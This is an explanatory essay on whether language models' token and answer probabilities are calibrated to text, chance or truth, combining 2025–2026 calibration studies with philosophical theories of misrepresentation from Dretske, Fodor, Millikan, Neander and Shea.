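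Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose turn the answer appears in. They showed each model a question with a candidate answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and measured its confidence in that answer. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, the probability of "True" was 15.8 percentage points higher on average. Printed percentages rose by 18.1 points, and ratings in words, from "very low" to "very high", rose by the equivalent of 26.8 points. The same options appeared in both positions, so position carried no information about which was correct.

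In the same experiments, calibration error varied widely with how the model's confidence was read. For the base version of Gemma 3 (27B), the error was 0.04 for the probability of "True", 0.34 for ratings in words and 0.52 for printed percentages.

### Printed confidence in 2026

Several 2026 studies measured the confidence that leading models state in their answers, and the results varied widely between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 for almost every answer. On questions with clean evidence, 123 answers were in that range. Their average confidence was 98.5, and 83% of them were correct. The figures were almost the same with buried evidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence. It also used more of the confidence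 scale, which matters because stated confidence that hardly varies is little help in identifying wrong answers.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. The earlier Gemini 3 had the second-best accuracy, but its calibration error was 0.27, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.5, which got only 41% right.

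*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.103, and was, if anything, underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. Scores generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

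A test on open mathematical problems comes closer to separating truth from text frequency. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It then assigned a probability to each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. When a resolved problem was paired at random with an unresolved one, the resolved problem had the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the problems were open, the training text contained no accepted answers whose frequency the probabilities could have tracked. The probabilities may still have tracked what mathematicians write about how hard each problem is.

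These are all printed figures from post-trained models. They don't show whether those models' token probabilities are calibrated, and they reveal little about what pretraining does by itself.

### Calibration over meanings

Base models are best for studying the effect of pretraining, but their token probabilities are hard to interpret on open questions. Asked for the capital of France, a model might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", and all three can lead to the same answer. If these tokens had probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the model could still answer Paris every time, though no single token would have a probability of 100%.

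Nakkiran and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assign to the meanings of answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped the answers that meant the same, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if this confidence matches how often the most common answer is correct. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of math problems.

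Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or in a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Calibration over meanings therefore behaves differently from calibration on multiple choice, which Kadavath and colleagues had found improves with size. A model that gets few questions right can still be calibrated over meanings if its answers to each question it gets wrong vary enough.

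The post-trained models were often overconfident. To narrow down the cause, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses were both fairly well calibrated. The third version was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and it was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that the miscalibration comes from training on preferences rather than from training on conversations as such.

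Reasoning step by step had a different effect, leaving base models underconfident on grade-school maths. Their chains of reasoning led to various answers, and the most common answer was almost always right, even when its lead was modest. Treating the size of that lead as the probability of being right would have underestimated the model's accuracy.

### Why training on tokens can calibrate answers

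Pretraining never scores a whole answer as right or wrong, so it is surprising that it produces calibration over answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration through the training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed.

Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its favourite answer 70%, but the text has that answer only 60% of the time. The model could make every wording of the favourite answer 6/7 as likely and every other response 4/3 as likely, turning 70% into 60% and 30% into 40%. The average saving, in bits per question, would be

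$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{6}{7} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{4}{3} \approx 0.03$$

So a simple adjustment would lower a miscalibrated model's penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over a given grouping of answers if and only if no adjustment of this type would lower its penalty.

Three further assumptions are needed to conclude from the proof that real models are calibrated. One is that pretraining leaves no easily learned way to reduce the model's loss further. Nakkiran and colleagues support this with proofs of related but weaker claims, and they note that the assumption doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor.

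Another assumption is that the adjustment is easy to learn. The model produces one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to change its probabilities from the first token on. To do this, it has to predict how its answer is likely to come out before it starts. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to several Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a maths question alone, the distribution of answers that the model itself would give, rather than the correct answer. Models for which this was easy were also better calibrated. The assumption explains why reasoning disrupts calibration, since a model that works out an answer step by step often can't predict it at the start.

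The remaining assumption is that the test questions and their answers resemble the pretraining text. The answers matter because the proof concerns the answer that follows in the text, while the experiments use an answer key. These mostly agree on trivia but may differ on TruthfulQA, which Nakkiran and colleagues name as a case where they would expect different behaviour.

### Does token calibration entail anything about truth?

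Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, seems to take the opposite view. Aboulalaâ grants that training pushes a model towards calibration because it uses a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. But the model learns to forecast which token comes next, not whether an assertion is true. Aboulalaâ writes that calibration on the first "entails nothing about the second". A model that is perfectly calibrated on tokens may still give a high probability to a false statement because the statement is a plausible continuation.

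This is logically correct, as the Great Wall example shows, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't deny it. They say that calibration over answers follows under certain conditions, one of which is that the training text resembles the test.

The disagreement is about two separate steps. Going from tokens to meanings is difficult because one answer has many wordings, and Nakkiran and colleagues propose an account of when a model can do it. Going from the text's meaning to what is true requires the text to be correct, which no fact about the model can guarantee. Aboulalaâ is mainly concerned with this second step. However, the base models' results on trivia would be very surprising to someone who read "entails nothing" as a prediction about actual models.

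The conflicting evidence on TruthfulQA probably has a similar explanation. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration when the model was shown lettered options, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues were considering open questions and didn't test calibration on TruthfulQA. A more revealing experiment would present the same misconceptions to one base model in both an exam and a casual conversation. If the model gave the false answers higher probability in the conversation, its probabilities would be tracking the kind of text the prompt resembles.

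Pretrained models are less good at distinguishing truth from falsehood outside quiz-like text. A model that gives "alcohol" a high probability after "When driving, it is not safe to drink" should give it a low one after "When driving, it is safe to drink". Richardson and colleagues tested many such relations, involving negation, mutually exclusive claims and paraphrases. They found that current pretrained models performed poorly, and that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some of the relations. A model can evidently be well calibrated on separate questions but inconsistent across related ones.

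### Facts that appear once

How often facts appear in the training text also limits how truthful a calibrated model can be. Aboulalaâ describes a theorem by Kalai and Vempala about facts with no learnable pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. According to the theorem, a calibrated model must produce false statements at a rate of roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text, whatever its architecture and even if the text contains no errors.

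The reasoning relies on an old statistical estimate by Good and Turing. If many items in a sample occur only once, the sample has probably missed many others. A model calibrated to the text must therefore leave some probability for facts the text does not contain. The model cannot distinguish these from plausible falsehoods, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

This is consistent with the finding that base models are calibrated over answers, because a model's probabilities can be calibrated even when nearly all its statements are false. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Its confidence in whatever date it prints is about 0.3%, and it would be right about 0.3% of the time.

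The theorem links text frequency to errors, not to confidence. To measure how confidence varies with frequency, researchers could take equally well-established facts, count how often each occurs in a model's training text, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. Higher probabilities for the more frequent facts would be some evidence that the probabilities follow repetition. This evidence would not be conclusive, because repetition is also a reasonable sign of truth, and a person who had read the same text might also be surer of those facts.

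### Known chances

Random devices let us compare a model's probability with an agreed chance. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin", and told them to respond only with the result. They ran each prompt five times, then five more times with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. The table gives GPT-4.1's average probability for the result it printed.

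| Prompt | Chance of any one result | Original wording | With "fair" or "random" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin | 50% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Six-sided die | 16.7% | 96% | 92.4% |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 33% | 52% | 50% |
| Playing card | 1.9% | 40% | 13% |
| Month and day | 0.27% | 36% | 2.8% |

Every result was possible, but the models' probabilities for them were far too high. Both models printed "heads" and rolled a four every time. The extra words brought some of GPT-4.1's figures closer to the true chances but made several of DeepSeek's worse. For example, DeepSeek's probability for the playing card it chose rose from 60% to 99.4%. DeepSeek's figures may be unreliable, though, because its average probability for a four under the original wording was only about 30%, and at that probability five fours in a row would happen less than 1% of the time.

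These figures don't match the chances. They probably don't match the text either, since writers must sometimes report tails. The most likely explanation is post-training, because any valid result is an acceptable response to "Flip a coin", even if the model prints "heads" every time. The prompts also didn't ask what the chances were. A model could give "heads" a probability of 100% here and still print "50%" when asked how likely heads is.

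In an experiment summarised by Toney-Wails and Wails, Lovering and colleagues gave language models prompts that determine the chance of each outcome. In one prompt, Billy reaches blindly into a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles, so the chance of blue is 85%, and the model has to continue with the colour he draws. Models from the Mistral, Yi, Gemma and GPT-4 families did not produce probabilities that matched such chances, and their probabilities changed with the wording of the prompt. But even a perfect predictor of text might fail this test, because an author who mentions 17 red marbles may well have Billy draw one.

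Raw token probabilities are a poor guide to chances, but they can still carry a lot of information about those chances. Dixon (2026) found this in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, using simulated cases where the exact probability of each state given the evidence was known. Dixon's method adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning and then corrects the totals. In an illustration, a model gives "urgent review" 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%, but gives them 20% and 40% when the same evidence is reworded. The more probable phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case is 60% both times. The correction, based on other cases with known answers, might then turn 60% into 51%.

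With both steps, the figures from two models recovered the correct probabilities on new cases. In a separate comparison on financial text, they did better than the percentages those models printed. Paraphrasing mostly left the figures unchanged, but the order of the evidence still affected them. The correction is a calibration function, like one for a gauge with misplaced labels. It shows that the information was there, but the person who built the function chose to make the result a probability of urgency.

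Evidence in the prompt can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are true. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence. Correct evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. With irrelevant evidence, GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions fell from 85% to 71%, although irrelevant evidence shouldn't change the probability of a hypothesis. But its accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, so the lower confidence was a reasonable guide to its performance. On maths problems, misleading evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

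### What the correlations leave open

The evidence establishes that when base models answer immediately, the probabilities of meanings correlate with truth on ordinary factual questions. It also shows that raw token probabilities after post-training are unreliable as chances and can change with wording and with who gives an answer. Whether any of these probabilities is about the text, the chance or the truth remains unsettled.

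Better test items alone would not settle what a language model's probabilities represent. Even if the probabilities followed the text in every case where the text and the facts disagree, that would not show that they represent the text. The fuel gauge with the leaking float follows the float and not the fuel, but its reading still counts as wrong. If every reading represented whatever it followed most closely, hardly any instrument could be wrong.

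## Finding a function that makes error possible

Suppose a child has a brain state that occurs whenever she sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow on a dark night. Most people would say that the state represents a horse, and that on dark nights she mistakes cows for horses. But if a state represents whatever it correlates with best, this one represents "horse or cow on a dark night", because that description covers every case in which the state occurs and "horse" does not. A cow on a dark night fits the description, so she makes no mistake.

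Any other apparent error disappears in the same way. If a toy horse or a blow to the head also produces the state, it joins the list of things that the state represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because "horse or cow at night" is a disjunction. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who gave the problem its best-known form, explains in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that causal theories take everything that can cause a state to determine what it represents, which leaves nothing further to determine whether the state is true.

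### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's first answer, in 1981, was that a state gets its content while the subject is learning. Suppose a teacher shows a child horses at close range and in good light, so that during the lessons the state occurs only when there is a horse. If a cow at night later triggers the state, the state still has the content it acquired in the lessons, and that content is false.

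Fodor calls this answer "ingenious but hopeless". Learning a concept has no definite end, so it is hard to see how the difference between truth and falsehood could depend on when learning ends. The answer also covers only learned states, so innate ones could never be wrong. But Fodor's main objection is that the answer fails even if learning does have a definite end.

Suppose a whistle marks the end of the lessons, and the child has never seen a cow at night. After the whistle she sees one, and it triggers the state. A cow at night would presumably have triggered it during the lessons too. Dretske's notion of correlation covers what would have happened as well as what did, so the state was already correlated during the lessons with things that are either horses or cows at night, and the child is right about the cow.

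Dretske could reply that if the child had mistaken a cow for a horse during the lessons, the teacher would have corrected her. But this reply makes the content depend on what the teacher intended to reward. An intention already has content, and the theory was supposed to explain content without presupposing any.

Another approach counts only causes that operate in normal conditions. In good light only horses produce the state, so it represents horses. Fodor had tried this, but came to doubt that it was enough. Even if the state represents a horse in good light, it doesn't follow that it represents a horse in the dark. Similarly, a tree's rings may represent its age when each took a year to grow. If a wood-boring insect leaves marks that look like rings, the marks could misrepresent the tree's age or correctly represent the insect's damage.

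Fodor points out that people have confident intuitions about such cases only when a thing is for something. A voltmeter that reads zero because its terminals have corroded gives a wrong reading. It would be strange to interpret that reading as "either no voltage or corroded terminals", because people know that a voltmeter is for measuring voltage. By contrast, the diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies slightly with both body temperature and air temperature. The coin isn't for measuring either, so there is no reason to say that its diameter represents one of them and that the other causes errors.

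### What a fuel gauge is for

In a 1986 paper called *Misrepresentation*, Dretske made function central. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, quotes the definition, which concerns what Dretske called functional meaning. A device d's being in state G means that w is F if and only if:

- d has the function of indicating the condition of w, and
- d performs this function partly by indicating, through being in state G, that w is F.

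For a fuel gauge, d is the gauge and w is the tank. The gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel the tank holds. It does so partly by pointing to "empty" when the tank is empty, so this needle position means that the tank is empty.

A loose wire in a fuel gauge produces the same kind of error as a stuck needle. If the needle drops to "empty" while the tank is full, the gauge misrepresents the tank as empty, because pointing to "empty" is how it shows an empty tank when it works properly.

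A gauge can also misrepresent when none of its parts has failed. In Cummins's example, the tank is full of water. The float rises as it would in fuel, the needle moves to "full", and the gauge misrepresents the tank as full of fuel.

These errors depend entirely on the function people assigned to the gauge. A mechanic who removes it from the car and uses it to test batteries gives it a different function, and the same needle position may then correctly represent a flat battery. Feser (2010), discussing Dretske's paper, explains that a doorbell that rings because of a fault still means that someone pushed the button, but only because of the purposes people have for doorbells.

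The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the height of a column of mercury in a glass tube can depend on both temperature and atmospheric pressure, so people can use it to measure either. Mercury expands by about 0.018% per degree Celsius. If a room warms by 20 °C at constant pressure, a barometer's 760-millimetre column therefore rises by nearly 3 millimetres. This rise is an error when the column is used as a barometer, and careful users correct for it, but it is the measurement when the column is used as a thermometer. If nobody has assigned the column a function, its height still carries information about temperature and pressure, but it can't be wrong about either.

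A device's function also limits what it represents. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote Dretske's remark that thermometers have the task of providing information about temperature, but not about which thing has that temperature. If a nurse mixes up two patients' thermometers, the readings are still correct, and it is the nurse who made the mistake. The notes question whether all devices are limited in this way, since a smart thermostat seems to represent the temperature of a particular floor.

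Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, separates a representation's topic from its comment on that topic. A fuel gauge's topic is the fuel in the tank, and its comment may be that the tank is almost empty. The topic can be clear even when the comment is poor. A distant, badly lit photograph of a black horse may show only a blurry spot. It is still a picture of a black horse, but it doesn't represent the horse as a black horse.

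### Functions that nobody assigned

A gauge can be wrong because its makers assigned it a function, but this does not explain how the makers themselves can be wrong. The gauge gets its content from their intentions, which also have content. If those intentions got their content from someone else's interpretation, that interpretation would need a source of content too, and the explanation would never end. Papineau (2016) therefore argues in *Teleosemantics* that some states must have meaning in their own right.

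Dretske distinguished three kinds of representational system, which *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises.

| Kind | Example | Do its elements indicate anything by themselves? | Where do its functions come from? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type I | Maps and codes | No | People assign them |
| Type II | Gauges | Yes | People assign them |
| Type III | Animals' sensory systems | Yes | They arise naturally |

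A pin on a map shows a ship's position only while someone keeps moving the pin. A fuel gauge's needle moves with the fuel level whether or not anyone uses it, but people gave it the function of showing that level. It is harder to explain how a type III system can have a function that nobody gave it.

Teleosemantic theories base content on functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most of their defenders explain natural functions by history. An organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin, even when damage prevents it from doing so. Similarly, a disconnected gauge still has the function of showing the fuel level. If a thing's function were only what it can do, it could never malfunction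 in this way.

Functions can also change. Penguins' ancestors had forelimbs whose function was flight, but penguins' flippers no longer have that function, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Many accept that learning can produce functions within an animal's lifetime.

### The magnetic bacteria

Dretske looked for a natural error that didn't depend on anyone's purposes, and considered some marine bacteria that have tiny internal magnets called magnetosomes. The magnets align the bacteria with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards magnetic north, so bacteria that swim north also swim down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere have reversed magnets and swim south, which also takes them down. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the North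 Atlantic, it swims up and dies. A bar magnet can also lead northern bacteria to the surface.

The magnetosomes misrepresent the direction of safe water in these cases only if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water. If their function is to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, their reading is correct, even though following it kills the bacterium. The bacteria's history fits both descriptions, because their ancestors found oxygen-free water by following the field. Dretske concluded that the bacteria were not a clear case of misrepresentation.

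Dretske thinks more complex organisms could provide a clear case. Suppose a bacterium also has a temperature sensor, and either the sensor or the magnetosomes can trigger an internal state, R, that makes it turn. Since each can trigger R without the other, R doesn't indicate a change in the magnetic field or a change in temperature, but it does indicate the direction of oxygen-free water.

Someone could still insist that R represents "a change in the magnetosomes or in the temperature sensor". Dretske replies that some animals can learn new signs of the same condition. The list of signs keeps changing for these animals, so if R has had a single function throughout, that function can only be to indicate the condition they are all signs of.

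Cummins objects that functions add nothing to this argument, because Dretske rules out the magnetic field on the grounds that R would not correlate with it even in ideal conditions. The disjunction problem also remains. If both mice and shrews cause a state, the argument doesn't settle whether the state's function is to indicate mice alone. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, similarly argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible.

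### Recruitment by learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that a state gets a natural function when learning recruits it to control behaviour. Suppose a pigeon can get grain by pecking a key, but only while a green light is on. The pigeon's visual system already has a state that indicates the light, but at first this state does not influence pecking. Each time the pigeon happens to peck with the light on, the grain strengthens the connection between the state and pecking, until the state makes the pigeon peck.

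The connection grew because the state indicated the light. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would seldom have produced grain. So on Dretske's proposal the state now has the function of indicating the light. If a fault in the pigeon's eye later produces the state in the dark, the state misrepresents the light as being on.

This partly answers Fodor's objection to the learning period. If a blue light had triggered the state during training, pecking would have produced no grain. The missing grain serves as a correction, like a teacher's. In the wild, such correction comes from the way food nourishes an animal and poison sickens it, so it does not depend on anybody's intentions. Some ambiguity remains because the green light and the grain went together throughout the training, so the history fits "the green light is on" and "pecking will bring grain" equally well.

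Recruitment also lets content help explain behaviour. Dretske observed that if a picture of a black horse covers a hole in a wall, a picture of a white cow could do so just as well, because what the picture represents has nothing to do with how it covers the hole. The pigeon's state, by contrast, came to cause pecking because of what it indicated. The philosopher William Ramsey still doubts that such states are more than relays. Whether they are depends on how the rest of the system uses them.

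By this time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dretske seems to have given up the claim that all determinate content requires learning. He still required learning for content that explains behaviour. The change allows innate perceptual states to be wrong, but it also reopens the question of why they represent distant objects rather than nearer causes.

### Producers, consumers and tasks

Ruth Millikan places much more weight on how a representation is used. On her theory, every representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Its content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the way that led to its survival in the past.

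For example, a beaver that senses danger splashes its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers survive when there really was danger. A splash therefore represents danger at that place and time, even if most splashes are false alarms.

The consumer's success can depend on conditions that are not part of the representation's content. A honeybee's dance represents the direction of nectar, because bees that follow it find food only if there is nectar in that direction. The bees also need gravity and oxygen, but these are present whether or not a bee dances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, several interpreters of Millikan therefore limit the content to conditions that are specific to the representation.

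Karen Neander starts instead with the system that produces the representation. In her account, a sensory state represents the cause that the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The system must have been sensitive to this cause in the past, because selection can't preserve a sensitivity that never existed.

The usual test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. The tongue mechanism feeds the frog only if the target is food, so on Millikan's theory the frog's visual state represents frog food. But the visual system has never responded to nutritional value, so on Neander's theory the state represents something small, dark and moving. If the frog snaps at a moving plastic pellet, the state is wrong on Millikan's theory and right on Neander's.

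Neander's theory still allows for error. A frog with a damaged thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. If the hand is large and looming, the frog's state misrepresents it as something small and dark.

The frog's eye also responds to light reflected from the fly, which raises the question of why the state represents an object rather than light. Neander answers that selection favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to objects, not the other way round.

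Paul Pietroski imagined animals called kimu to show what is wrong with Millikan's approach. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, because it was useful for leading kimu to places without them. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would run to a red flag even if the flag were surrounded by snorf.

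Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red, as it does on Neander's theory. Millikan accepts the surprising result and replies that a state need not represent what causes it. Nutritional value is invisible, so a tortoise that represents something as food must represent more than the features that affect its eyes.

In Nicholas Shea's theory, a whole system has a task function when it produces an outcome robustly, across various inputs and conditions, and something has stabilised its production of that outcome. Natural selection, learning and the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival can all do this. Shea also allows design to supply the function. An internal state represents the condition whose correlation with that state explains how the system achieves the outcome. Unlike Millikan's theory, Shea's does not require a clear division between producers and consumers, so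 it can cover systems whose parts are too interconnected to separate.

### What the theories imply about the bacteria

Millikan's theory treats the magnetic bacterium's propulsion machinery as the consumer. This machinery kept earlier bacteria alive only when they faced oxygen-free water, so the alignment of the magnetosomes represents the direction of that water.

Neander's theory suggests that the alignment represents the magnetic field, since the magnetosomes respond to magnetism and not to oxygen. It is less clear whether a bar magnet can make the alignment wrong. It can if selection favoured responding to the local field as a means of responding to the earth's field, because the alignment then represents the earth's field. But Neander's theory concerns sensory and perceptual systems, so it may not apply to bacteria.

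On Shea's theory, a bacterium with only one way of finding safe water may not represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example of a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes. The closing isn't robust enough for representation, but it would be minimally robust if changes in light also caused it. A bacterium that used temperature as well as magnetism could likewise qualify. Its alignment would then probably represent the direction of oxygen-free water, because the correlation between the two explains how it survives.

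| Theory | What the alignment represents | Southern bacterium in the North Atlantic | Northern bacterium misled by a bar magnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dretske (1986) | Nothing determinate | No clear error | No clear error |
| Millikan | Direction of oxygen-free water | Wrong | Wrong |
| Neander | Direction of the magnetic field | Right | Right, unless it represents the earth's field |
| Shea | Direction of oxygen-free water, if anything | Wrong | Wrong |

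The theories disagree even though they give the same account of how the bacteria move and why they evolved. A fuel gauge doesn't cause this kind of dispute because its makers can say that it is for measuring the fuel and not the height of the float, whereas natural selection has no intentions that could settle the question.

### When a state has several functions

Stich objected that Dretske's theory leaves content indeterminate, and the bacteria show why this objection threatens any theory based on natural functions. Neander illustrates the problem with antelopes whose blood carries an altered form of haemoglobin. The altered haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen, so they could live on higher ground, where better pasture made them healthier and helped them reproduce. Each of these effects contributed to the haemoglobin's selection, so each could count as its function.

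The frog's detector had a similar series of effects. Responding to small, dark, moving things helped the frog catch them, catching them fed the frog, and being fed helped it reproduce. Even if small, dark, moving things were not always food, both properties would help explain why the detector survived.

In *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (1996), Jason Richardson responds to Stich with a general analysis of functions. Millikan and Neander each have a rule that selects a different one of the frog's effects. Nicholas Agar combines the two, so that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving frog food. Others accept some indeterminacy. Karl Bergman, for example, compares it to vagueness and argues that it probably doesn't extend to human beliefs.

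So a teleosemantic theory can make content determinate, but its defenders still have to justify the rule it uses. Neander argues that scientists need contents about visible features to explain how a frog sees. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's account of the kimu by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. These arguments assume different purposes for talking about content. If both purposes are legitimate, perhaps neither rule is correct for every case.

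### Useful signals that are usually wrong

Dretske's theory requires a state to indicate a condition reliably before it can acquire the function of indicating it. Peter Godfrey-Smith has pointed out that an animal may do better with an unreliable signal.

Suppose a rabbit hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, and foxes cause 10 of them. A cautious detector fires for all 10 foxes and for 200 harmless rustles. A strict detector fires for only 5 of the foxes and never for a harmless rustle. If a needless dash for cover does the rabbit 1 unit of harm and a missed fox does 100, the cautious detector's errors do 200 units of harm and the strict one's do 500. Selection would favour the cautious detector, even though foxes cause fewer than 5% of the rustles that set it off.

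On Dretske's strict definition, the cautious detector's signal never indicated a fox, so indicating foxes can't be why the detector survived. Millikan's theory handles the case more easily, because foxes were present on some past occasions and those occasions explain the detector's survival. On her theory, the signal therefore represents a fox and is wrong about 95% of the time.

A defender of Dretske could say that the signal's function is to indicate a raised risk of foxes. Nearly all the signals that are false alarms on Millikan's theory would then be correct. How often a signal is wrong therefore depends on whether its function is to indicate a fact or the probability of that fact.

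Fodor raised a related worry about functions in general. If a mechanism has the function of producing a state only when a certain condition holds, then the state is true whenever the mechanism works properly. This seems to imply that only a malfunctioning mind can have false beliefs. But a healthy person can easily believe something false on misleading evidence. Millikan can avoid this result because a mechanism in working order can still fail to perform its function when its surroundings are unsuitable, as when a healthy frog snaps at a pellet.

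### A duplicate without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles in a swamp produced an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman would talk as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If functions come from history, his brain states have no functions, and on most teleosemantic theories they have no content either. He would then have no true or false beliefs, which many people find hard to accept.

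Some philosophers respond by denying that functions require a history. For Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes would therefore have a function as soon as he came into existence. However, critics have attacked Nanay's account, and it makes a trait's functions depend on claims about what would happen.

Others defend the historical theories. Millikan and Neander compare content with water. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water was impossible, because water is H₂O. In the same way, people can imagine that Swampman has beliefs even if beliefs require a history. Papineau instead grants that Swampman might have beliefs and treats teleosemantics as a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some critics reply that the mere possibility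 of a Swampman with beliefs conflicts with the aim of explaining what content consists in.

The historical view is easier to accept for instruments. If lightning produced an exact copy of a fuel gauge, its needle would move correctly as soon as someone connected it to a tank. But until someone gave the gauge a use, its readings could not be wrong. Swampman is a harder case because people's beliefs don't seem to depend on anyone's using them, and because he would apparently be conscious. If something looks red to him, one of his states already seems to represent something as red.

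A new thought also lacks a history of its own, even in an ordinary person. No ancestor survived by thinking about quarks, and tomorrow doesn't cause anyone's thoughts about it. Millikan answers that new states can derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them. An octopus may produce a skin pattern that no octopus has had before, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus against the surrounding rocks, because the mechanism that made it has the function of camouflage. Similarly, a mechanism for recognising faces can produce a state with the function of recognising one particular face. It is much less clear how to extend this account to concepts such as democracy, though every naturalistic theory of content has difficulty explaining them.

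### Does representation become too cheap?

The bacteria also suggest that these theories may set too low a standard for representation. Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations, and Shea's seems to include many plants and bacteria. Tyler Burge, a philosopher of mind, objects that describing something as a representation should help explain something in a distinctively psychological way. A biologist can explain how a bacterium reaches the sediment by describing its magnet, the earth's field and the history of selection. In Burge's view, adding that the magnet represents the direction of safe water explains nothing more.

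Marc Artiga defends the theories by accepting that very simple organisms have representations. He argues that describing them this way is useful and that Burge's objection assumes what it needs to prove. Shea likewise argues that content has a real explanatory role in the systems the theory includes. Content can explain why a bacterium's behaviour succeeds in one place and fails in another, though a biologist could give much the same explanation by saying where the field leads to safe water.

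Others add a requirement that excludes the simplest organisms. Burge holds that genuine perception involves constancy mechanisms, which track a property while sensory stimulation changes. For example, someone walking away doesn't appear to shrink, even though their image on the observer's retina gets smaller. Peter Schulte argues that a teleosemantic theory can simply require sensory systems to have such mechanisms. Patrick Butlin thinks this requirement is unnecessary. He proposes instead that the processes that generate the consumer's behaviour must be separate from those that coordinate it with the surroundings.

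## Deciding what training gives model probabilities the function to do

A language model's developers choose the penalty that shapes it and can log every step of training, so they can establish what pretraining rewards. Biologists, by contrast, have to infer what natural selection favoured in the magnetic bacteria. If functions come from history, it should therefore be unusually easy to find out what a model's probabilities are for, but philosophers still disagree about whether pretraining gives anything in the model a function that concerns the world.

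### What pretraining rewards

At each point in the text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a proportion $p_k$ of the texts with a given beginning continue with token $k$, and the model gives that token a probability of $q_k$. The average penalty then has two parts:

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k + \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

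The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which the model's probabilities don't affect. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far those probabilities are from the proportions in the text. It is never negative and is zero only if $q_k = p_k$ for every token. So the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match these proportions, which makes the penalty a proper scoring rule for forecasts of the next token.

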